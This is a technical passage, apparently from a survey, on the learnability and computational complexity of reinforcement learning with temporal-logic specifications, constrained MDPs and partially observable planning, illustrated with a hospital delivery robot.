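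They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the pharmacy within 30 steps" is finitary, but "eventually pharmacy", "always not ward" and the delivery robot's full specification are not.

The counterexample for "eventually pharmacy" needs only three states. The robot stands on a landing with two call buttons. Each press brings a lift with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In one building, the left button's lift goes to the pharmacy and the right button's goes to a sealed basement. In the other, the destinations are swapped. For any p > 0, the robot reaches the pharmacy with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the correct button, and never reaches it if it keeps pressing the wrong one.

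Until a lift comes, the robot's observations are the same in both buildings. Whatever policy it settles on, its success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because any sequence of presses that leads to the pharmacy in one leads to the basement in the other. No policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both buildings if ε is below ½, and a learner that has seen no lift fails in at least one of them with probability at least ½. The chance that N presses bring no lift is (1 − p)^N. Keeping the failure probability below δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

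N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is 230 presses if p is 0.01, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions stay the same as p shrinks, so no formula that uses only those numbers, ε and δ can bound N. The result holds even if the learner can sample any state and action directly and has unlimited computing power.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a repeating run whose verdict can change after any number of repetitions. For "always not ward", one such run stays in the corridor forever, because entering the ward at any point would violate the formula. They relabel a slightly larger version of the two buildings so that waiting on the landing produces the repeating part. One lift then continues the repetition and the other reverses the verdict, so the learner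 again has to find out which lift is which.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot must reach the pharmacy within 30 steps and p is one in a million, even the correct button succeeds with a probability of only 0.00003, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most that amount. Over a fixed horizon, a transition so rare that a large sample misses it can't affect the result much.

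Without a deadline, tiny errors in the probabilities can reverse the best choice. Suppose the robot must stay out of the ward forever and can either wait in a corridor or dash for a permanently safe room. If waiting is perfectly safe and the dash always ends in the ward, the robot should wait. But if each step of waiting has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the ward, and the dash has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the safe room, the robot should dash, because waiting forever fails with probability 1.

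Discounted values, by contrast, change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. Alur and colleagues use this difference to rule out a broader class of translations, which may also modify the environment. If each step in the modified environment uses at most one step in the real one, no translation from safety to discounted reward can ensure that policies nearly optimal for the reward are also nearly optimal for the original requirement.

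### Changing the objective

Since finitary formulas are learnable, a designer can add a deadline. With a limit of 600 steps, the safe route correctly scores 1 and the risky route 0.9. With a limit of 400, the safe route scores 0. The designer must therefore know how long good behavior may need in order to choose the deadline, just as when choosing γ.

Discounted logics make the deadline random. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, formulas look like ordinary LTL but have a different meaning, because a temporal operator can expire at each step with a fixed probability. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.01 per step, the 500-step safe route finishes in time with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, which is also its score with γ = 0.99.

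*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives uniform continuity as a general test for learnable objectives. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted rewards pass because, as section 1 showed, distant steps barely change the total. "Eventually pharmacy" fails because a run's score can change from 0 to 1 after any number of steps.

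Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if computation is unlimited. An objective is also learnable with finite computation if some procedure can approximate its value to any desired precision. The paper applies these results to discounted reward machines, geometric LTL and Bozkurt and colleagues' reward scheme with fixed parameters. These conditions are sufficient for learnability but not necessary.

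These guarantees apply only to the substitute objective. With γ = 0.99, a PAC algorithm reliably finds the risky route, because that route has the higher discounted score. More samples make this mistake more likely, because they help the algorithm optimize the discounted score more accurately.

### Parameters that are correct only in the limit

Some translations have a parameter and are correct once it is close enough to 1. In a 2019 method by Hahn and colleagues, each visit to an accepting state of the product moves the robot to an end state with probability 1 − λ, and the learner maximizes the probability of reaching it. A run with infinitely many such visits reaches the end state with probability 1, but a run with only n, which violates the requirement, still reaches it with probability 1 − λ^n.

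Suppose a robot visits the pharmacy 100 times and then gets stuck forever. It has violated "always eventually pharmacy", but scores 0.63 with λ = 0.99 and 0.01 with λ = 0.9999. How close λ must be to 1 depends on how many visits a failing policy can make before it gets stuck, which depends on the unknown probabilities.

Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors instead. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discount the future by γ₁, while other states give no reward and discount it by γ₂, which is closer to 1. If γ₂ were exactly 1, a run with n accepting visits would again score 1 − γ₁^n. Alur and colleagues explain that, for both methods, some parameter value is high enough in each environment, but nobody can compute it without the transition probabilities. Engineers therefore tend to pick a large default value.

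Large values also make learning harder, since rewards become rarer or more distant. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how to choose the parameters, even with some knowledge of the environment. Its method uses a model checker to compute how often learned policies satisfy the formula and to tune the parameters. This works on benchmarks, where the model checker has access to the probabilities.

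Yang and colleagues tested several of these algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy kept rising as p fell. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell when to stop sampling.

### Average reward with memory

Averaging rewards over the whole run removes the preference for early arrival. If a machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the robot first reaches the pharmacy, the expected long-run average equals the probability of arriving. The safe route therefore scores 1 and the risky route scores 0.9.

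Rewarding repeated visits creates a new problem, because a robot that risks violating the specification can earn more than one that always satisfies it. Suppose the reward machine gives 1 per visit, and one robot visits the pharmacy every 1,000 steps forever. It satisfies "always eventually pharmacy" with certainty, and its average reward is 0.001. Another robot takes a risk. With probability 0.9 it can visit every second step forever, and otherwise it gets trapped and never visits again. Its expected average reward is 0.45, even though it violates the specification with probability 0.1. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels can avoid this problem in every environment. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could.

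In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove that every omega-regular objective, a class that includes all of LTL, can be translated into long-run average rewards. The translation needs memory. Suppose a robot must visit a charging point exactly once. A robot that visits once and then waits in the corridor forever completes the task, while a robot that waits there without ever visiting does not. Without memory, both earn the same reward per step in the corridor, so their long-run averages are equal.

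The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The machine tracks the formula's automaton and stores a list of accepting end components, the regions of the product where a robot can satisfy the formula forever. The list includes one permitted action for each state in these regions. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step inside such a region until the robot takes an action that isn't permitted, and 0 from then on. Without this rule, a robot could enter the region that contains the corridor and the pharmacy, wait in the corridor forever and still receive the full reward.

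If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also records every transition seen so far and uses this record to update the regions. A newly discovered transition cancels any earlier penalty. Keeping the record makes the machine exponentially large. With 20 states, 4 actions and 3 automaton states, there are 4,800 possible transitions and up to 2^4800 sets of them. A program can store one such set in 4,800 bits, but a standard learning algorithm would treat each set as a different state.

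To learn from the average reward, Le and colleagues run a discounted PAC algorithm in rounds. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and every policy after some round is optimal. This showed that an algorithm can learn LTL objectives in the limit, which settled another question from the 2021 framework. But there is no way to know when the policies have become permanently optimal. In the two-route example, with a reward of 1 per step after arrival, the discount factor isn't high enough to favor the safe route until round 4,699.

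Restricting the environment and the formulas allows a simpler method. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, so it can't get trapped and the 0.9 gamble above can't arise. They also consider only absolute liveness objectives, which no finite stretch of behavior can violate. Their algorithm converges to an optimal policy without ever resetting the robot, and it can also maximize a second reward among the policies that satisfy the formula.

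"Always eventually pharmacy" is an absolute liveness objective, but "always not ward" isn't, because a single entry violates it. A designer could weaken the ban to "eventually always not ward", but the robot could then enter the ward any finite number of times.

### Learning with knowledge of the environment

Knowing something about the transition probabilities can restore a PAC guarantee. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the chance that a working call button brings no lift in 10,000 presses is at most about 1 in 22,000. Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm in 2014 that relies on such a minimum. Fu and Topcu gave one the same year that requires knowledge of which transitions are possible.

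*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time T instead. Under any deterministic stationary policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Within T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. A run of T steps is therefore usually enough to show which states the robot will keep visiting forever.

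The algorithm assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough is certain to lead to success, which encourages exploration. It computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops when the policy can reach only states whose actions it has tried often enough. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

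An experiment on a small grid with 12 product states, 4 actions and T = 19 used ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the paper's theorem requires about 71 million samples for each state and action. The run took 40 minutes, and the theorem guarantees only a policy within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best. Every observed policy was optimal, which suggests that the bound is too cautious.

A designer who doesn't know T can bound it using the smallest transition probability, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. On this grid, that probability is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, even though 19 are enough.

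The learner can also guess the minimum transition probability. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) run a PAC algorithm in stages. Stage k assumes a minimum transition probability of 2^−k and uses the same value for the allowed error and the failure probability. The PAC guarantee holds once the assumed minimum is low enough. Once the allowed error is also smaller than the gap between the best and second-best deterministic stationary policies, any policy that meets the guarantee is exactly optimal.

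If the true minimum is 0.001 and the gap is 0.1, both conditions hold from stage 10. The chance that stage 10 or any later stage returns a suboptimal policy is then below 0.2%. But a user who knows neither number can't tell that the conditions hold from that stage. The paper deals with reaching a target, but established methods reduce general omega-regular objectives to that problem. The paper's guarantee is stronger than that of a 2025 result by Majumdar and colleagues, which allows infinitely many suboptimal policies.

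Another approach is to report only what the data support. *DARSY* (2026), a tool for systems with unknown dynamics, takes sampled transitions and a formula from a fragment of LTL. It returns a policy and a lower bound, at a confidence level the user chooses, on the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. This bound can be valid but too low to be informative. If the robot on the landing has never seen a lift, its data also fit a building where no lift ever comes, so no useful lower bound is possible without further assumptions.

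### Checking a policy from samples

Verification faces the same obstacle. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether samples can confirm that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. Successful test runs can't prove this, because other runs might never reach the target. When the transition probabilities are known, a ranking supermartingale can serve as proof. This function gives every state a nonnegative number that falls, on average, by at least a fixed positive amount at each step before the target.

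Suppose the robot waits at the pharmacy door, which opens with probability 0.01 per step. We can assign 100, the expected wait in steps, to the door state and 0 to the pharmacy. After one step the average is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the number falls as required, by 1 on average. If the door opened with probability q, the average drop would be 100q, so the same certificate is valid for every positive q but not for q = 0.

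An overseer who has seen only a shut door can't distinguish these cases. Akshay and colleagues prove that no sample size calculated only from the number of states, the number of actions and the allowed failure probability is always enough to learn a certificate, or to check one that someone else supplies. Neither task is possible until the crucial transition has appeared in the samples, even though checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

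Learning is again possible if the minimum transition probability is known. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, computes the expected times to reach the target in the estimated model, and uses them as the certificate. If the estimates are accurate enough, the certificate is also valid in the real environment. In experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the estimates were less accurate than the theorem requires. The overseer still has to get the minimum probability from another source, such as the design of the door, because samples can't rule out a rarer transition that hasn't happened yet.

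## Maximizing reward under constraints

The translations in section 5 put the whole specification into a single reward. A designer can instead keep part of it outside the reward, as a limit that no amount of reward can outweigh. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost C(s, a) and a budget B to an MDP. The agent maximizes its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost from exceeding B. For the delivery robot, the reward could count deliveries and the cost could count entries into the ward. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own budget.

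### The linear program for an expected budget

Total cost, like total reward, is linear in the discounted visit counts ρ(s, a) from section 2, which are also known as the policy's occupancy measure. To optimize over them directly, we need to know which tables of numbers are the visit counts of some policy. They are the nonnegative tables that satisfy one equation per state s′:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

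Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the last sum runs over all states and actions. The equation sets the discounted number of visits to a room equal to the probability of starting there plus the discounted number of times the robot moves into it or stays in it.

Every policy's counts satisfy these equations, even if the policy depends on history. Conversely, *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that every occupancy measure corresponds to a policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives such a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′) and can take any action in states with no visits. This policy depends only on the current state, so a history-dependent policy can never beat the best stationary one.

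The CMDP is therefore a linear program that maximizes Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a) subject to the balance equations and one inequality, Σ ρ(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ B, for each budget. A CMDP with 20 states, 4 actions and two budgets has 80 unknowns, 20 balance equations and two budget inequalities. If runs have a fixed length, the unknowns can instead be the probabilities of each state and action at each step, as in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026). Some temporal-logic requirements also fit this form, and *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) treats them as lower limits on a probability.

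In the single trip from section 1, the route through the ward is worth 0.9 and the route around it 0.656. If the hospital tolerates an expected 0.1 ward entries per trip, the optimal solution to the linear program is for the robot to go through the ward with probability 0.1, for a value of 0.68. With a limit of 0, the robot always goes around, because a quantity that is never negative and averages zero must be zero on every run.

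The solver also produces a multiplier for each budget, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as the price of the constraint. Here the multiplier is 0.244, the gain in value per extra expected entry, which is also the threshold for the ward penalty in section 1. Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty would not work, because no fixed penalty makes the 10% mixture the only optimal policy. With a penalty of 0.244 per entry, the robot would be indifferent between the routes and might always take the ward.

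The robot needs only limited randomization, because a linear program like this one has an optimal solution with no more positive unknowns than equations and budgets combined. Each state the robot visits has at least one positive unknown, so with a single budget the robot needs to randomize in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

### What a strongly polynomial algorithm changes

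Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the method is only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations, not just the work in each one, grows with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

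Megiddo formalized this goal in 1983, and Tardos reached it for some important special cases in 1985 and 1986. Her 1986 algorithm works whenever the entries of the constraint matrix are small whole numbers. In a CMDP, the matrix contains the transition probabilities, the costs and the discount factor, which need not be small whole numbers. For example, if a door opens once in a million steps, its probability of opening takes several digits to write. As late as October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* called the general problem an outstanding open question. OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on November 24, as Kalai reported.

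Since a CMDP with an explicit model is a linear program, the algorithm applies to it directly. The bound on the number of operations is now the same whether the model's probabilities have three digits or 300, although each operation takes longer on longer numbers. Previously, the complexity depended on the length of the model's description, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026).

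This settles a famous question but doesn't make any of the hard problems in this section easy. CMDPs with explicit models were already in P, and a succinct model can still produce an exponentially large linear program. The hard problems below require choices that a linear program can't express, such as doing an errand completely or not at all.

OpenAI's release also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts explains that a simplex method that only walks along edges from corner to corner therefore can't be polynomial in the worst case. The smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and practical simplex codes don't walk strictly along edges. Ordinary MDPs don't have this obstacle. If every state is a possible start, the corners of the region of visit counts are the deterministic policies, and changing one state's action at a time connects any two of them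 in at most |S| moves, so short paths exist, though a particular rule may not find them.

### Policies that never randomize

Suppose a robot chooses once between acting, for a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and doing nothing. With a budget of 0.5 on expected cost, it can flip a fair coin to decide whether to act, and earn 0.5 on average. A deterministic policy has to do nothing and earns 0.

A designer might still want one. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But ruling out randomization makes the problem NP-hard, as Feinberg proved in 2000. A robot with three optional errands and a battery of 10 units shows why:

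| Errand | Charge needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

If only the expected charge has to stay within 10, a randomizing robot can always do A and do B with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 14.6. It picks errands in order of value per unit of charge and does the last one with whatever probability uses up the remaining charge. This greedy method is fast for any number of errands. A deterministic robot must either do an errand or skip it. Its best choice is to skip A, the most efficient errand, and do B and C for a value of 14. Choosing which errands to do within the charge limit is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With 40 errands there are 1.1 trillion possible selections.

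### Budgets that hold at every moment

A more practical flaw is that the randomizing robot needs 11 units of charge in 80% of its runs and gets stranded. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a car can run out of fuel even when its expected fuel use is within budget. They study anytime constraints, which require the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every step of every possible run.

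An almost-sure constraint is slightly weaker, since it limits only the final total cost of each run. The two differ when costs can be negative. A robot that uses 12 units of energy and then recharges 4 ends with a total of 8, which satisfies an almost-sure budget of 10, but a 10-unit battery would have run out before the recharge.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the decision version of maximizing reward under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and deterministic costs. The reduction is from knapsack, as in the errand example. Step i offers item i, with the item's value as reward and its weight as cost. Allowing randomized policies doesn't make the problem easier, because every run such a policy may produce has to satisfy the budget. The robot can therefore replace each random choice with the highest-value option among those it might pick, at no loss.

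In these problems, a small change in the budget can also change the best value sharply. If the battery holds 9.9 units instead of 10, errands B and C no longer fit together, and the best value falls from 14 to 9. Under the expected budget, it falls only from 14.6 to 14.46. This jump is why linear programming, which varies everything continuously, doesn't work for these problems.

The robot must also remember how much of its budget it has used. Suppose its budget is 1, its first step uses either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it may then do an errand that uses 1 and earns a reward of 100. If the robot remembers what the first step used, it can do the errand whenever that was 0, for an expected reward of 50. Without that memory, it must always skip the errand because it might exceed the budget, so its reward is 0.

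Remembering the running total is also enough. McMahan and Zhu pair each state with the cost so far, starting from zero. They allow an action only if no possible outcome would exceed the budget, then solve the resulting problem as an ordinary MDP. In the battery example, the charge used is 0 or 6 after the first errand and 0, 5 or 6 after the second, because 11 would exceed the budget. With 40 errands, a battery of 100 units and charges in whole units, there are at most 101 totals to track at each step. If charges have nine decimal places, there can be billions. The method is therefore efficient when costs are coarse but takes exponential time when they are precise.

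### Two budgets at once

McMahan and Zhu prove that with two anytime constraints, finding even one policy that satisfies both is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a poor approximation to the best reward unless P = NP.

Suppose a robot has two batteries that hold 50 units each and has to do five errands that need 27, 24, 19, 16 and 14 units. Each errand has to run on a single battery. The errands need exactly 100 units in total, but no split gives each battery 50. The closest is 51 and 49, so the robot has no feasible policy. In general, the robot has to divide a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is the NP-complete partition problem. With 50 errands, there are about 560 trillion ways to split them.

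The problem is easier if the budget can be exceeded slightly. For example, the split into 51 and 49 would work if each battery could supply 2% more than its rating. McMahan and Zhu give an algorithm that rounds running costs down to a coarse scale. Its policy earns at least as much reward as any policy that stays within the budget, and exceeds the budget by no more than a margin the designer chooses. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if no single cost is too large compared with the budget or the size of the model. A designer can use it when a small overrun is acceptable, as an extra 2% of staff time usually is, but not when the budget is a hard limit, such as a battery's charge.

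### Giving up reward instead of the budget

McMahan's method keeps the budget exact and gives up a little reward instead. It is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which means that for any ε it returns a deterministic policy within ε of the best, in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε. It handles a single constraint, which can be expected, almost-sure or anytime. Nobody had known whether such a scheme existed for any of the three, and the question had been open for nearly 25 years for deterministic policies with an expected budget.

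The scheme finds the policy that uses the least budget to earn at least a given reward, then picks the largest reward for which that policy stays within the limit. The state records how much reward the robot still has to earn, which McMahan calls a value demand. At each step, the robot chooses an action and sets a new demand for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least the old demand.

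For example, suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability, and the robot must still collect an expected reward of 10. The target can be 10 on each floor, or 20 on one and 0 on the other. The better choice depends on how much of the constrained resource the robot must use to collect reward on each floor. With many possible next states, choosing the targets is itself a knapsack problem, so the scheme sets them one state at a time and keeps a rounded running total.

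Rounding demands is safe here because it affects only rewards, so the robot may earn slightly less than it should. If costs were rounded, an overspent budget could go unnoticed. The errors build up over steps and states, so the grid has to be fine. For runs of 10 steps in a model with 20 states and ε = 0.1, the spacing is about 0.0005.

If no reward exceeds 1, the running time grows as H⁷S⁵A/ε³, where H is the number of steps and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For the example above with 4 actions, that is about 1.3 × 10^17 operations, or four years at a billion operations a second. The theorem shows that the problem doesn't require exponential time, but the scheme in this form is too slow for even a small building. McMahan describes a faster variant and leaves open how much more the running time can be reduced.

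Unless P = NP, no such scheme exists for chance constraints, which require the total cost to stay within the budget with at least a given probability. Even with one chance constraint, finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, because the constraint can contain two requirements. Suppose the robot must deliver at least 100 packages in at least 99% of runs, which is a budget of −100 if each package has a cost of −1. Each errand delivers a fixed number of packages but carries a small risk of a crash that destroys the whole load. The robot needs errands whose packages add up to at least 100 and whose combined risk is at most 1%, which is again a knapsack problem. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, at least one of which is as reliable as the mixture.

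### Budgets that apply after every history

An expected budget is also an average over all possible runs from the start. A policy can satisfy it by being very safe in most runs and very unsafe in a few. A policy can also seem acceptable at the start of a shift but become too risky by the time the robot reaches a narrow corridor full of people.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) therefore gives every state s a threshold θ(s). After any reachable history that ends in s, the robot's expected discounted cost from then on may not exceed θ(s). An anytime constraint instead limits the cost the robot has already accumulated.

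The first example has three states, which we can place in the hospital. The robot starts with equal probability in the laboratory, carrying fragile samples, or in the laundry, carrying linen. From either room it goes to a corridor, where it drives either slowly or fast, and the run ends. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 but causes a jolt, which has a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 in the laboratory and 1 elsewhere.

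A stationary policy acts the same way in the corridor whatever the robot is carrying. Any chance of driving fast would give the laboratory a positive expected cost, so the robot must always drive slowly and earns 0. A robot that remembers where it started can drive fast when it is carrying linen. It then earns the reward one step after the start in half of all runs, so this policy is worth γ/2, or 0.45 when γ = 0.9.

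In an ordinary CMDP, stationary policies are both optimal and easy to find. Here they are neither. Gan and Mandal prove that finding a stationary policy close to the best stationary one is NP-hard, even if it may violate the thresholds slightly. They start from formulas with three-part clauses that either have a solution or are far from having one, in the sense that every assignment fails at least a fixed share of the clauses. The construction works as follows:

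- The robot starts at a random clause and chooses one of its three parts, or gives up and earns nothing. It passes through a state for that part and then reaches a state for the variable in it.
- At the variable, the robot can take nothing, or take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1.
- A part such as "x" already pays a reward of γ at a cost of γ on the way. Its threshold is also γ, so the robot must then take nothing at x.
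- A part such as "not x" pays nothing on the way, so the robot earns something only if it takes the reward at x.

A stationary policy makes the same choice at x regardless of which clause led there, so its choices define a truth assignment, with "take nothing" for true and "take the reward" for false. A clause yields the full reward only if the literal chosen from it is true. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy has value γ³, or 0.729 with γ = 0.9. Otherwise, every stationary policy has a value lower than γ³ by a fixed margin.

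A robot that remembers which part it chose can take nothing after "x" and the reward after "not x", earning γ³ on every formula. The ban on memory therefore makes this problem hard, whereas in the agent design problem of section 4, removing an agent's memory made it easier to decide whether a suitable agent existed.

### Value-set iteration

A table for a history-dependent policy can be exponentially large, so Gan and Mandal avoid writing one out. Their algorithm, value-set iteration, computes for each state the set of (reward, cost) pairs that feasible policies can achieve from that state.

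In the corridor, the robot can achieve every pair on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by choosing how often to drive fast. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, the same choices give the line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.9). All of these pairs are allowed in the laundry, but the laboratory's threshold of 0 allows only (0, 0). The best pair overall is halfway between (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), which gives the reward of 0.45.

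When states can recur, the algorithm starts each state's set as a square large enough to contain every possible pair, then shrinks the sets in rounds. In each round, a pair stays in the set for state s if it meets the threshold and the robot can produce it from a random choice of actions followed by pairs still in the next states' sets. The sets never grow, and they converge to the correct ones. The algorithm has to start from large sets because the update has other fixed points. For example, if every set is empty, every set stays empty.

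The robot keeps track of one target pair. At each step, it uses the target to choose an action, possibly at random, and to set a new target for each state that may come next. In the corridor, it drives slowly if the target is (0, 0) and fast if the target is (1, 1). The target serves much the same purpose as McMahan's value demand, since both replace the history with a requirement on the future.

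The exact sets are polygons that may gain exponentially many sides, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid. For a fixed discount factor, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, 1/ε and 1/δ. The resulting policy has a reward within ε of the best and exceeds each threshold by at most δ. With γ = 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, the grid has about 16 million points per state, and the theoretical version tests every point in every round. The published code looks only for the corners of each polygon, and on an instance with 4 states and 5 actions it converged in 37 rounds. Each additional kind of cost adds a dimension to the grid, so with three costs the same tolerances would need at least 2.5 × 10^14 points per state.

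The output is a program that computes the robot's action from its history, which is harder to inspect than a table with one row per state. However, the sets can serve as evidence that the program works. An overseer with the explicit model can solve linear programs at each state to check that every corner of every set splits into an action and targets inside the next states' sets. If every corner does, the guarantee holds, and the overseer doesn't need to search through histories.

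### How the constraints compare

Checking a stationary policy is usually much easier than finding one. For an expected budget or thresholds after every history, the overseer solves a system of linear equations. For almost-sure and anytime budgets on runs of fixed length, they work backward from the last step to find the worst total. Chance constraints are again the exception. If each of 40 errands uses its full charge or none with equal probability, the exact chance of staying within budget depends on how many of the 1.1 trillion combinations fit, and counting them is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. Simulation still gives a good estimate, by the sampling bound in section 1.

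The table gives the complexity of finding the best policy when there is one cost, the model is explicit, and the agent can see the state. For runs of fixed length, the state includes the step number. "Approximable" means that a polynomial-time scheme gets within any chosen ε of the best reward without exceeding the budget. The deterministic entry in the last row follows from the errand problem by setting loose thresholds everywhere except at the start.

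| Constraint | Any policy | Deterministic policies | Stationary policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Polynomial | NP-hard, approximable | Polynomial |
| Chance | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy |
| Almost sure | NP-hard, approximable | NP-hard, approximable | NP-hard |
| Anytime | NP-hard, approximable | NP-hard, approximable | NP-hard |
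| After every history | Polynomial to within ε of the best reward and δ of each threshold | NP-hard | NP-hard even to approximate |

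## Agents and overseers who cannot see the whole state

The results in section 6 assume that the agent sees the whole state. The delivery robot would have to know at every step whether each of the hospital's 20 doors is open, but its camera covers only the doors of the room it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent with a partial view like this. It adds a set of signals to an MDP, with a probability for each signal in each state. The agent receives a signal after every step and must choose its actions based on the signals it has received so far.

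### Beliefs and memory

An agent can summarize everything it has observed in a belief, which gives the probability of each state. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every action and signal. Suppose staff unlock either the east door or the west door at the start of a shift, with equal probability, and trying the locked door sets off an alarm that ends the run. At each step the robot's camera reports which door is unlocked, and it is right 80% of the time. One report of "east" raises the probability that the east door is unlocked to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If "east" leads by k reports, the odds that the east door is unlocked are 4^k to 1.

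A memoryless policy, which reacts only to the latest report, picks the right door at most 80% of the time here. A robot that waits until one door has five more reports than the other picks the right one with probability 1,024/1,025.

Treating each belief as a state turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP, but usually a huge one. A belief about 20 unseen doors assigns a probability to each of about a million patterns. The number of reachable beliefs can also grow exponentially with time. With four possible signals per step, there are 4^30 (about 10^18) signal histories after 30 steps.

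### Planning for a limited number of steps

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning in an explicit POMDP is PSPACE-complete. The problem is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward when the number of steps is at most the number of states. An algorithm needs only polynomial memory because it can explore the tree of actions and signals one branch at a time.

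The hardness proof uses the game from section 4 in which an agent and its environment take turns setting the variables of a formula. An explicit POMDP has too few states to record all the settings, so it picks one clause at random at the start and hides the choice from the agent. The state records only the clause, the current step, and whether a setting has made the clause true yet. For the mapmaker's formula from section 1, with 410 clauses and 150 variables, 123,000 states are enough. Because the agent can't see which clause was picked, it can't just satisfy that one, and it is certain to succeed only if its settings make every clause true.

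In this construction, an agent that satisfies only 409 of the 410 clauses still succeeds 99.8% of the time. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) lowers that chance by repeating the test m² times for m clauses and paying a reward only if the agent passes every time. With 168,100 repetitions, a valid coloring still always succeeds, but if the map has no valid coloring, the chance of success is below 10^−178. So even for an agent that receives no signals, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward unless P = NP. For agents that use their whole history, approximating the best value to within any fixed factor would require P = PSPACE.

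Memoryless policies are short enough to write down, but finding the best one is NP-hard. In a reduction that Lusena and colleagues retell, a robot goes through a Boolean formula clause by clause. It observes the current variable but not the clause, and its action sets the variable to true or false. If that value satisfies the clause, the robot moves to the next clause. Otherwise it tries the clause's next variable, and it fails when none are left. A robot without memory has to give each variable the same value in every clause, so its policy is a truth assignment, as in Gan and Mandal's reduction in section 6.

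Suppose the reward is 200 for finishing and 1 for failing. A policy that earns at least 1% of the best possible reward must then finish whenever the formula has a solution, so finding a policy with even this weak guarantee is NP-hard. According to Lusena and colleagues, finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one is also NP-hard.

Checking a memoryless policy is still easy for an overseer who has the explicit model, because the overseer can analyze the resulting Markov chain even though the robot can't see its states.

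### Runs without a time limit

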